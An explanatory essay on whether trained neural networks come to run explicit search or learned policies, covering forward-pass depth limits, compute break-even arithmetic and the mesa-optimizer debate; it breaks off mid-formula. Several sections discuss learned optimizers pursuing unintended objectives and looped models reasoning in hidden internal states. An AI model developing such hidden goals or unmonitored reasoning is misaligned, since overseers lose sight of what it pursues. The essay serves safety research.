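# Amortized policies, explicit search and the runtime cost of planning

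## Learned policies and explicit search: what each is and what each costs

A system that has to act, such as an animal or a chess program, can choose its actions in two broadly different ways. It can apply a rule that links situations to actions, or it can work out what several possible actions would lead to and take the one with the best result. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call the rule a policy and the second method search. A good policy usually takes long training but then needs little computation to use, while search needs less preparation but more computation at every decision. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. A network of the usual kind has only a fixed number of computing steps each time it runs, so anyone who wants to know what sort of system training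 will produce needs to consider how much computation search takes.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "If it is raining, take the bus; otherwise cycle" is a policy for getting to work. A policy can involve any amount of calculation. In an *amortized policy*, most of the computation happens during training, so each later decision takes only one small computation. For example, a commuter may take wrong turns and arrive late in the first months of driving a route, but after years turns left at the bakery without thinking about it.

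*Explicit search* means generating several candidate actions or plans at decision time, evaluating their predicted results and choosing among them. When the bridge closes, the same commuter searches by comparing how long the ring road, the ferry and the train would take. *Look-ahead* is a weaker notion. It means using a representation of future states or moves to choose the current move, whether or not the system compares alternatives. A driver who changes lane because her turn-off is half a mile away is looking ahead, even if she never considered staying in her lane.

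Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, has a related pair of terms. *Model-free* choice relies on stored values or habits that reward has built up, and *model-based* choice uses a model of what actions lead to. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, an article on eating behaviour, gives the example of someone who stops at the same coffee shop every day on the way to work. The daily stop is probably a model-free habit, but deciding to make coffee at home after finding the shop closed takes a model. The difference shows most clearly when circumstances change. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, a paper on how habit and mental simulation might work together, describes a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze with water at the left end. A rat that goes left because it expects water and wants it will soon change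 course if it stops expecting the water or stops wanting it, whereas a rat with a long-trained habit tends to keep turning left even when the reward has gone.

Model-based agents often search before acting, but they don't have to. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from planning in the background, where an agent uses its model to improve a policy and later acts from the policy alone. For example, someone who rehearses a new route on Sunday evening and drives it without thought on Monday has planned in the background.

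### The fixed depth of a forward pass

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before it. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*. Calculations within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers themselves must run in sequence because each needs the previous layer's output. The number of serial steps in a forward pass therefore depends on the number of layers, and is the same for easy and hard questions.

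*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit on sequential computation in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer with L layers, information travels at most L steps during one pass. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process but does not make the computation deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes a token (a word or piece of a word) and reads it back as part of its input, so writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence. A family of circuits in the complexity class TC⁰ can reproduce a single pass. The size of these circuits may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but their depth stays constant.

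He and colleagues demonstrated the limit with a puzzle. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them; the task is to give the final arrangement. Anyone can get it right by writing down the arrangement after every instruction. The mathematical version is the "word problem" of a finite group, and they trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on such problems with lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote out the running result solved problems of every length, while models that had to answer in one pass did well only when the list was short enough to track in that pass. Extra layers let the one-pass models handle longer lists before their performance collapsed.

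The limit applies more to the number of sequential steps than to the total number of calculations. A wide layer performs many calculations at once, so this result doesn't rule out a network comparing a few moves in parallel within one pass. But a single pass cannot carry out a search in which each step depends on the last and the number of steps grows with the difficulty of the problem.

### Solving afresh and solving in advance

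The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the two approaches the names *direct* and *amortized optimization*, which DragonGod (2023), in *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, summarised and set side by side. Let s be a situation, a an action, and U(s, a) a measure of how good the predicted result is when the system takes action a in situation s. A direct optimizer computes

a∗(s) = argmax over a of U(s, a),

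where "argmax" stands for the action at which U is largest. It solves this problem afresh for every s it meets.

An amortized optimizer does its solving beforehand. Take N situations s₁, …, s_N for which someone has already found the best action a∗(sᵢ). Write π(s; θ) for the action that a network with parameters θ gives in situation s, and ℓ for a loss, a number that measures how far the network's action lies from the correct one. Training then chooses

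θ∗ = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(sᵢ; θ), a∗(sᵢ) ),

which are the parameters with the smallest average loss over the solved cases. From then on the system acts by computing π(s; θ∗). The measure U does not appear in that last expression. It shaped the parameters, by way of the solved cases, and the finished network can run without it.

The word "amortize" means to spread out a cost, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces its use in this field to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. Amos also describes a way to train without solved cases, which adjusts θ to maximize the mean of U(sᵢ, π(sᵢ; θ)), the score of the network's own action in each situation. This version suits reinforcement learning, where scores are available but correct answers seldom are. It also works better when a situation has several equally good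 answers. A network trained on solved cases in which some drivers swerved left round an obstacle and others swerved right may learn to average the two and steer straight ahead.

One commenter on DragonGod's summary objected, correctly, that a language model also takes an argmax when it is set to always pick the most probable next word. But it maximises a different quantity. The policy has already computed the probabilities, and picking the largest requires no prediction of what each word would lead to. In direct optimization, U scores predicted results, and nearly all the computation goes into obtaining those scores.

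With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would reach the true maximum of U, while an amortized one would, on DragonGod's account, converge to the best description of its training data. A chess program that searches can play very strongly given only the rules and enough computing time, but a purely amortized player has to learn from a very large number of games. The difference matters for AI safety mainly in unfamiliar situations, where DragonGod holds that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while the function an amortized system has learned constrains what it does. This constraint does not guarantee good behaviour, because the learned function may generalize poorly to cases unlike those in training.

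### The price of a decision

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30. A program that searches every line four moves ahead, two for each side, therefore has about 30⁴ = 810,000 end positions to evaluate, while a learned policy evaluates the current position once.

Every further move multiplies the work by 30. At three moves for each side, Shannon counted about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a millionth of a second each. Following every line to the end of a 40-move game would mean about 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon also considered the opposite extreme, in which the machine looks up the correct move in a "dictionary" of every possible position. The lookup would be almost instant, but the dictionary would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. A neural network comes closer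 to the dictionary than Shannon thought feasible because it generalises, with some error, from the positions in its training data instead of storing every position separately.

Whether the training is worth its price depends on how often the system will have to decide. Let F be the one-off cost of training, S the cost of one decision by search and P the cost of one decision by the policy. After n decisions the searcher has spent nS and the policy F + nP. The two totals are equal at

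n = F / (S − P),

and beyond that number the policy is cheaper.

If computation is measured in network evaluations and the search uses the same network to judge its end positions, then P = 1 and S = 810,000. If training takes the equivalent of a trillion evaluations, the policy breaks even after about 1.23 million decisions, or some 31,000 games of 40 moves. This figure is sensitive to the depth of the search. Looking only two moves ahead takes 900 evaluations, which raises the break-even point to about 1.1 billion decisions. A more selective search raises it further, and the policy never breaks even against a search that needs no more than one evaluation per decision. Shannon reports an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, examined 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing a move. Against a search that evaluated only 44 positions,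 the policy would break even after some 23 billion decisions.

Training may consist largely of search. If search supplied the N solved cases, F is at least N × S, and the formula puts the break-even point above N decisions. A policy trained on a million solved positions must therefore make more than a million decisions before it saves computation overall. Training on scores instead of solutions avoids these searches.

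Amos reports timings from outside games, for a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, in this case images of handwritten digits. For each image, the autoencoder needs the solution to a small optimization problem. Solving a batch of 1,024 such problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the amortized network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speedup (the rounded timings give 20,000). If training the network took an hour, it would save that much time after 450 batches.

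The break-even formula counts only computation, so the comparison holds only if the policy's decisions are as good as the searcher's. According to Amos, a network without access to the objective works best when the solutions vary predictably from case to case and the range of cases is not too large. When those conditions fail, the policy saves computation but makes worse decisions.

### A range from reaction to search

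DragonGod treats direct and amortized optimization as the ends of a spectrum. A thermostat is at the amortized, reactive end. It compares the room temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, without predicting outcomes or weighing alternatives. A single pass of a neural network takes far more calculation and can respond to far more varied situations, but it also maps a situation to an action in a fixed number of steps.

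Further along the range are systems that Amos calls semi-amortized, in which a network makes a first guess and the system improves it over several steps using the objective. A* search (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes, is nearer the far end, which is exhaustive search, where every option is examined. A* keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the most promising one, judged by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Its place in the range can vary widely, depending on how good that estimate is. With a perfect estimate, A* goes more or less straight to the goal, much as a policy would. If the estimate is zero everywhere, it spreads out in all directions and its work approaches that of an exhaustive search.

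Where a system falls on the range also depends on the resources needed to evaluate an option. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, contrasts selection, which tries out candidates and keeps the best, with control, which gets only one path through the world and has to steer well along it. Demski argues that if evaluating an option took infinite resources, a selection process would have to output one choice without evaluating it and would become pure control. If evaluation took almost no resources, the process could check every option and output the best one.

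Demski's two categories can also nest, so they do not map neatly onto the range. A chess program controls a real game, in which every move counts, by running a selection process inside its model of the game. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula, without any search. How a system computes its decisions and how effectively it steers are therefore separate questions. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper on AI safety that Demski quotes, defines an optimizer by its internal process, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Demski objects that this definition leaves out things like plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent search.

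### The question and three answers

Views differ on whether training a network with a fixed number of serial steps per action will produce learned reactions or a search aimed at outcomes. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that limited compute favours learned policies, because a search inside the network would waste time and memory. In Millidge's view, the architecture also makes powerful search hard to build. Others argue that training favours search, because a short procedure with a simple objective is more compact than the long list of particular responses it can replace. A third view is that capable agents will combine the two, using learned policies to propose and judge options and a search to choose among them, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

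## The case that limited compute favours learned policies over search

Human programmers usually want short programs, because these are easy to write and check, and a programmer's time costs more than the computer's. According to *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an August 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, this preference explains much of the expectation that AI systems will search. If running time doesn't matter, the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually a search with a simple objective. Bogosort, an extreme case, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until the items are in order. The program takes only a line or two to write, but sorting 20 items would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average. Description length measures only the size of the program, not its running time.

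### A fixed budget

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts every parameter to reduce the network's error. It does not change the network's size or the number of steps in its computation. The post gives the example of a computation limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters toward the best approximate answer possible within those limits. A search inside the network would use computation and memory that could have gone to a better policy, so the post's author expects training to produce something else, perhaps "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

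The memory limit can constrain the search very early. A hundred kilobytes hold 25,000 numbers of four bytes each. If the network uses 1,000 numbers to represent one chess position, there is room for 25 positions, which is fewer than the 30 or so moves available on a typical turn.

The argument against search is that it uses steps that could otherwise improve the policy. As the author explains in a reply, gradient descent does not favour faster programs, because it holds time and memory fixed. A network runs all 50 steps whether or not it needs them. If a good policy needs only half the steps on an easy task, the argument gives no reason to expect that the other half won't contain a search. It applies only while more computation would still improve the policy, which is probably usually the case for a language model trained on very varied text.

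Since 2022 the largest models have grown far more in other respects than in depth. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put frontier models at around 100 layers, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A layer contains many elementary operations in sequence, however, so the number of layers understates the serial work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated that the longest such sequence in the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has at most 11,662 operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

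depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width (how many numbers represent each token), S the length of the input in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and an input of 1,024 tokens, this gives 48 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 3,600 operations. Most of them go into adding up long lists of numbers in pairs, so they are not 3,600 separate steps of reasoning. Doubling the width raises the total only to 3,792, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

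Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that shallow networks plan badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits of manageable size cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. But if no shallow circuit can compute the best plan in every case, a shallow learned policy will sometimes miss it too, so the practical question is whether planning within the forward pass or a learned policy approximates it better.

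### A worked example with 48 layers

Suppose a network has 48 layers and needs 8 of them to simulate one move and judge the result. Each simulated move starts from the position the previous one produced, so the network can look at most 48 / 8 = 6 moves ahead. To compare alternatives, it must hold every line of play at once in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

Suppose the activations can hold 1,000 positions. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking two moves ahead produces 30² = 900 lines, which fit. A third move would produce 27,000, so the network runs out of room after two moves, with 32 of its layers still unused. It could continue by keeping only, say, the best 33 lines after each move, which gives 33 × 30 = 990 continuations. But ranking and discarding lines also takes layers. If it takes 4 layers per move, each move takes 12 layers in total, and the network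 can look only four moves ahead.

Alternatively, the network can use all its computation to judge the current position once. That judgement gets all 48 layers and the full width, whereas each judgement in the search gets 8 layers and a thousandth of the width. The single judgement therefore gets about 6,000 times as much computation, if computation rises in proportion to width. The network can use the extra computation to recognise subtler patterns, such as a weak pawn structure that will lose the game 20 moves later, far beyond what a six-move search can see.

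The search also has to be accurate at every step. Suppose the single judgement finds the best move 70 percent of the time, and one mistake in simulating six moves is enough to spoil the search's choice. If each simulated move is correct 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, all six are correct only 53 percent of the time. Each would have to be correct about 94 percent of the time for the search to match the judgement. The search is also harder to learn, because every layer in a standard transformer has its own parameters. Layers 9 to 16 can't reuse what layers 1 to 8 learn about simulating a move, so gradient descent has to build the simulator six times.

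Search still does better when there are few options at each step and the situation offers no useful patterns. In a randomly generated maze with six forks in a row, each with two branches, the 2⁶ = 64 routes fit easily among 1,000 places, and six steps of simulation are just enough to follow them all. Experience of other mazes doesn't help predict which branch is right in this one, so a network relying on it would choose correctly at the first fork only half the time. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts this exception and expects that training on randomized mazes could well produce an inner search. That search would not extend far, though, since a seventh fork in this example would require 56 layers.

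### Loops and branches

Millidge's argument is more about the network's structure than the amount of compute it uses. Search programs usually repeat one procedure many times and branch as they go, spending more effort on promising branches than on poor ones. A standard forward pass has a fixed length, has no recurrence (it cannot send a result back to an earlier layer), and offers little support for branching. Millidge concludes that it would be "quite challenging" for a powerful search to form inside such a network, but is fairly uncertain and adds that larger networks or better architectures could change the answer.

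He also allows for small exceptions. Researchers have found that language models can do linear regression, which means finding the straight-line rule that best fits a set of examples, from examples in the prompt. The network may do this by internally running a few rounds of something like gradient descent. This improves a single guess over a fixed number of rounds, so the network doesn't need to branch or store many alternatives.

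One reply to Millidge was that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. The idea that it needs recurrence and iteration comes mostly from search over graphs, such as route-finding, and a network without loops can compute a very large range of functions. This is a fair objection to any claim that direct optimization is impossible without loops. The 64 routes in the maze example need no loop, because the network can lay out the six rounds one after another. The objection is weaker for long searches, because the limit on serial steps applies however training arranges the layers.

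The same commenter added that language models imitate goal-directed people well, which suggests that something close to search happens within the forward pass. Another commenter answered that a model trained on so much text could have learned heuristics that produce the same behaviour. Good imitation fits both explanations, so distinguishing them requires measurements inside the network.

The premise that networks have no loops is also weakening. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes how a recurrent network could send the vector from its last layer back to the first layer for more processing, without turning it into text. Sheffield and colleagues explain that a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times, has a serial depth equal to the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. If the 48-layer network ran through its layers three times,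 it could follow a line for 18 moves, and the later passes could reuse the first pass's simulator. It could still hold only 1,000 positions at once.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's flagship model has such a design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth could still have doubled or tripled since the models just before Astra, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In the 48-layer example, doubling the depth would extend one line from 6 moves to 12. A model that passes its internal state from one step to the next, instead of written words, could gain much more depth, because every step adds to it.

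### What reward does to a policy

*Shard theory*, a set of ideas about how training gives an agent its values, offers a different reason to expect learned reactions. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, developed its central claim that reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as a rule for grasping an object when it looks like rubbish and lies in the middle of the camera's view. The rewards do not strengthen a plan to press the button, because thinking about the button did not lead to the rewarded actions.

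Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching the only red object in a room, training favours reaching red things as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, yet most people do not organise their lives around having as many as possible.

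This fits the mathematics of amortized optimization, in which the finished policy runs without the measure U used to train it. Turner's analysis covers model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. He agrees that a system optimizes for reward if it searches for actions and scores them by reward, and he suggests that the important factor is how much of the system's optimization comes from search at runtime.

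*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, records a disagreement between Turner and the writer Gwern. Turner holds that the conditions under which reward becomes the target are too narrow to cover future, more powerful agents, whereas Gwern argues that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it.

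Turner's claim is about what an agent aims at, so even if he is right, the agent could still pursue its aim by search. The robot, for instance, might compare several routes to the bin. Shard theory therefore counts against a search for reward specifically, and the case against inner search in general still depends on how much computation search requires and on the structure of the network.

### What counts as search

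In the post, "search" means what Demski calls selection, trying out candidates and keeping the best, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whose claims the post disputes, replied that he meant a process that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing possible actions and checking their consequences is only the brute-force version, which he calls "wildly inefficient".

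A* counts as search under both meanings, since it can solve many different problems and often examines millions of candidates on the way. Human reasoning is harder to classify. Wentworth observes that human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies and very little on particular solutions, and he takes this as an example of advanced search. The post calls human reasoning "not very search-like" because people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly.

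The author pointed out that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, even though it calculates the solution of a set of linear equations without trying any candidates. Another commenter thought the definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that a search must work across many kinds of problem, which excludes methods made for a few. The narrow definition also changed later in the discussion, when the author extended it to systems that behave as if they were going through solutions, especially in situations unlike their training. Under that version, a network could count as searching because of how it fails in new situations, even if it never compares two options.

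One commenter described a middle case in which a network learns many heuristics about what usually works and uses them to guide a much more efficient search. In the layer-budget example, if heuristics could reduce the 30 legal moves to the 3 most plausible, looking six moves ahead would produce 3⁶ = 729 lines, which fit in the 1,000 places. The heuristics must then be good enough to keep the best move in the list and fast enough to run within the 8 layers allotted to each step. The author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but would not describe a few rounds of gradient descent inside a network as very search-like, because most of the problem-solving would happen in whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal.

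Which meaning of "search" is used affects the post's conclusions about safety. Its author suspects that, at a given level of ability, search is more brittle than other methods and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. A network trained directly to act might then be safer than one that writes programs to solve problems, since the programs could inherit human programmers' preference for search with a simple objective. One critic accepted that networks may not learn to go through long lists of solutions but was not much reassured, because a system that solves problems in Wentworth's broad sense could raise the same concerns. Earlier in the exchange, the author had argued that humans owe their success more to language and accumulated culture than to individual search, but admitted to having only vaguely described an alternative algorithm. The critic answered that the importance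 of culture does not make search unimportant, and doubted that a collection of heuristics could invent a steam engine without a long process of trial and error.

For search in the narrow sense, the fixed-budget argument is strong when a problem has many options per step, because two moves use up even a thousand parallel positions, and weak when it has few. The argument applies much less to search in the broad sense. The chess master in de Groot's experiment examined 44 positions, and the example network's memory could hold many times that number. A network that broke problems into parts and checked a few dozen possibilities might stay within its budget, provided the chain of dependent steps was short. Runtime cost doesn't determine whether training would produce such a network.

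## The case that training favours search because it is compact

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that training would produce a network that searches, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. They expect training to favour one when the task is varied, when good performance needs a policy too complex to store, and when the training method is biased towards simple solutions. Tic-tac-toe, by contrast, needs no search because a few rules give perfect play.

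### Varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking the best of 1,024 options therefore takes 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance, or the network can do it at runtime.

Suppose a task comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits of selection to spend. Building a network that can supply x bits of its own at runtime uses up f(x) of them, and training has to divide the rest among the N versions. Each version then gets a total of

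(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. The x bits are not divided by N, because the network applies all of them to whichever version it meets.

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With two versions, the best x is 1, and nearly all of the 5,000.5 bits per version come from training. With 100 versions, the best x is 50, and runtime search supplies 50 of the 125 bits per version. With 200 versions, the best x is 100, and all of the training goes into building the searcher.

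Hubinger and colleagues note that x is limited by the computation a network has at runtime. Suppose the limit is 10 bits, roughly what a network would gain by picking the best of 1,000 lines of play. At 200 versions, search then raises the total only from 50 bits to 59.5. At 10,000 versions, it supplies 10 of the 11 bits. In this model, a tight runtime limit lowers the performance any network can reach in a very varied world, but search still contributes more there than stored reactions do.

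The argument's weak point is its assumption that every version needs its own policy. A chess player who learns why doubled pawns are weak can use the lesson in millions of positions, so training doesn't have to divide its optimization among them. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague. They also accept that when developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, as they did with many models in 2019, training will probably do most of the optimization and leave a network of well-tuned heuristics.

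### Policies too complex to store

The compression argument is that a program that searches for a solution can take fewer bits to store than the solution itself. Suppose the way through a large maze passes 5,000 junctions with two branches each. Storing the route takes 5,000 bits, one for each turn. A general program for finding a path through any maze might take 1,000 bits, which is shorter than any stored route with more than 1,000 such junctions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a training method with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze.

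Chess and Go have far more positions than any network could store, yet one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works well across all of them. By contrast, a network learning random labels gains nothing from search, because the labels contain no pattern to compress. The argument therefore applies best to tasks whose details vary widely but whose structure stays the same.

Training on tasks that involve people may further favour search. People often plan, so a network that predicts what they will do may need some machinery for planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the network could reuse this machinery for its own decisions.

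### A search that accepts any goal

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that compression favours search in a broad sense, which Wentworth calls general-purpose search. One procedure handles many goals and can be given a new one without being rebuilt, a property he calls retargetability.

Retargetability saves space because planning usually means solving smaller problems, each with its own goal. A driver planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle might look for a route to Sacramento, then to Portland, then to Seattle. A single route-finder that accepts any start and end can handle all three legs. If each route-finder takes 1,000 bits, storing this one takes 1,000 bits, while storing a separate one for each leg would take 3,000.

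An efficient search also needs heuristics, and storing separate ones for every goal would use up much of the space that search saves. Wentworth gives two reasons to think separate heuristics are unnecessary. First, a procedure can generate some heuristics, for example by dropping a constraint and solving the easier problem that remains. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing which passage to try first. Second, some heuristics depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar does well to look for a free slot first, whether planning a meeting or a holiday.

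A planner who begins with the free slot doesn't have to compare thousands of complete plans, so this kind of search could take much less computation than brute force. Wentworth expects training to favour it if the network's architecture can express it and the training problems are varied enough. His examples show that a general search can be compact and fairly efficient, but not that it would fit into a fixed number of layers.

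### Length against running time

Hubinger and colleagues concede that their argument depends on what training penalises. A penalty on description length favours learned optimizers, but a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. They also expect less pressure towards search inside a network when programmers supply a search around it, such as the tree search in a game-playing program, because a second search would then add less.

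The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, defined the cost of an output as the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time, minimised over all such programs. Levin used natural logarithms. In the form now usual, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives, the cost of an output x is

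Kt(x) = min over p and t of { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p outputs x within t steps },

where |p| is the length of p in bits.

The logarithm comes from a method for trying every program at once. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes this method, which gives a program of length |p| bits a share 2^(−|p|) of the available time, so shorter programs run faster. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^|p| × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length increases this sum by as much as doubling its running time does.

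Suppose a search program is 1,000 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps per decision, while a stored policy is a million bits long and takes 2¹⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search takes about 18 minutes and the policy about a microsecond. They rank as follows under different penalties.

| Penalty | Search program | Stored policy | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Search |
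| Length plus log₂ of steps (Levin) | 1,040 | 1,000,010 | Search |
| Length plus one bit per 2²⁰ steps | 1,049,576 | about 1,000,000 | Policy |
| Length, with a cap of 2³⁰ steps | over the cap | 1,000,000 | Policy |

The difference in speed barely changes Levin's penalty, and the search would have to run for 2^999,010 steps before the two costs were equal. A cap on running time, by contrast, adds no penalty up to the limit and excludes any program that exceeds it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) draws the same distinction between Levin's cost and time-bounded complexity, written Kᵗ, which is the length of the shortest program that runs within a time limit fixed in advance.

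A network of fixed depth resembles the cap because it runs all its layers whether or not they are needed. The 50-step network in the fixed-budget argument performs about 2³² multiply-adds per run, but a search in which each step depends on the previous one can take only 50 steps.

So people who expect search because it is short and people who expect heuristics because they are fast may both be reasoning correctly but assuming different penalties. The cap still allows some searches. If the 1,000-bit program stopped after 2³⁰ steps and still chose well, it would meet the cap and still be shorter than the policy. A program that combined 100,000 bits of heuristics with a search of 2²⁸ steps would also meet the cap and be a tenth as long as the policy.

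Length matters under a cap only if training rewards short descriptions. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, and the million-bit policy would fill less than a ten-thousandth of that. If such a network is trained on a single narrow task, there is little pressure to compress. The pressure grows when the network has to learn so much that it runs short of room, because the 999,000 bits saved on one task can then improve performance on another.

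### From short descriptions to trained networks

Wentworth argues that gradient descent favours policies with short descriptions, even when the network has room to spare, because more parameter settings produce them. For example, in a network whose parameters are 1,000 switches, a policy that needs 100 specific switches in the right position leaves the other 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce it. A policy that needs 200 has only 2⁸⁰⁰ settings. The simpler policy fills 2¹⁰⁰ times as much of the parameter space, so training is more likely to find it.

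In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the host suggested to Hubinger that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that a network that searches and a network full of heuristics could behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. In that case, which network training produces depends on the other biases of the training process, including any preference for simplicity.

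One objection is that a network's weights do not look like a short program. A weight matrix is a table of numbers, and a typical one has no description much shorter than the table itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by more than 10 bits. A million 16-bit parameters take up 16 million bits whether they carry out a search or store a list of responses. Gradient descent also sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues themselves contrast this with evolution, which selects DNA and so shapes the brain only indirectly. This "information funnel" puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, and ordinary deep learning has no equivalent.

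The reply is that the relevant description specifies a behaviour, not one particular table of weights. Suppose one in every 2^1,000 settings of the weights produces the behaviour. Someone who tried settings in a fixed random order would expect to find one that works after about 2^1,000 attempts, and its position in the order is a number about 1,000 bits long. Those 1,000 bits identify the behaviour, even though any single set of weights that produces it takes 16 million bits to write out.

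This reply keeps the link between simplicity and training but changes the measure of length to how much a given architecture has to get right. A procedure that is short in a programming language may be long by this measure. A program can repeat a step with a loop that takes a few bits, but a standard transformer has to store the step again for each repetition, so six rounds of simulation at 1,000 bits each would take 6,000 bits. A looped transformer would avoid most of this duplication, and Hubinger and colleagues list such weight-sharing among the sources of a bias towards simplicity.

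Experiments on small networks support the idea that simple behaviours fill more of parameter space. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 128 possible input combinations, which allow 2¹²⁸ functions. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. They then weakened this bias in some networks by starting from more widely spread weights, and trained networks with the original and weaker bias on 64 of the input combinations. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the correct function was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

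Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by writing out the network's 128 answers as a string and testing how well a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated stretches, could compress it. A list of the best moves in 128 chess positions would probably look irregular to this method, although a short program could generate it by searching for long enough. The experiment is therefore evidence of a bias towards functions with visible regularities, but it gives little reason to expect a bias towards short programs that take a long time to run, such as search.

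Volume also does not explain everything that training does. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared networks trained by gradient descent with typical random networks that fit the same training data perfectly. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the random version of the basic network classified 28.5 percent of new images correctly, and the trained version 58.7 percent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The gap shrank in most comparisons as the data grew, so volume may explain more of the result in larger training runs. However, the networks were small, and each weight could take only two values.

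Larger amounts of data may also weaken the preference for short solutions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it minimised

L(p) + N · D(p),

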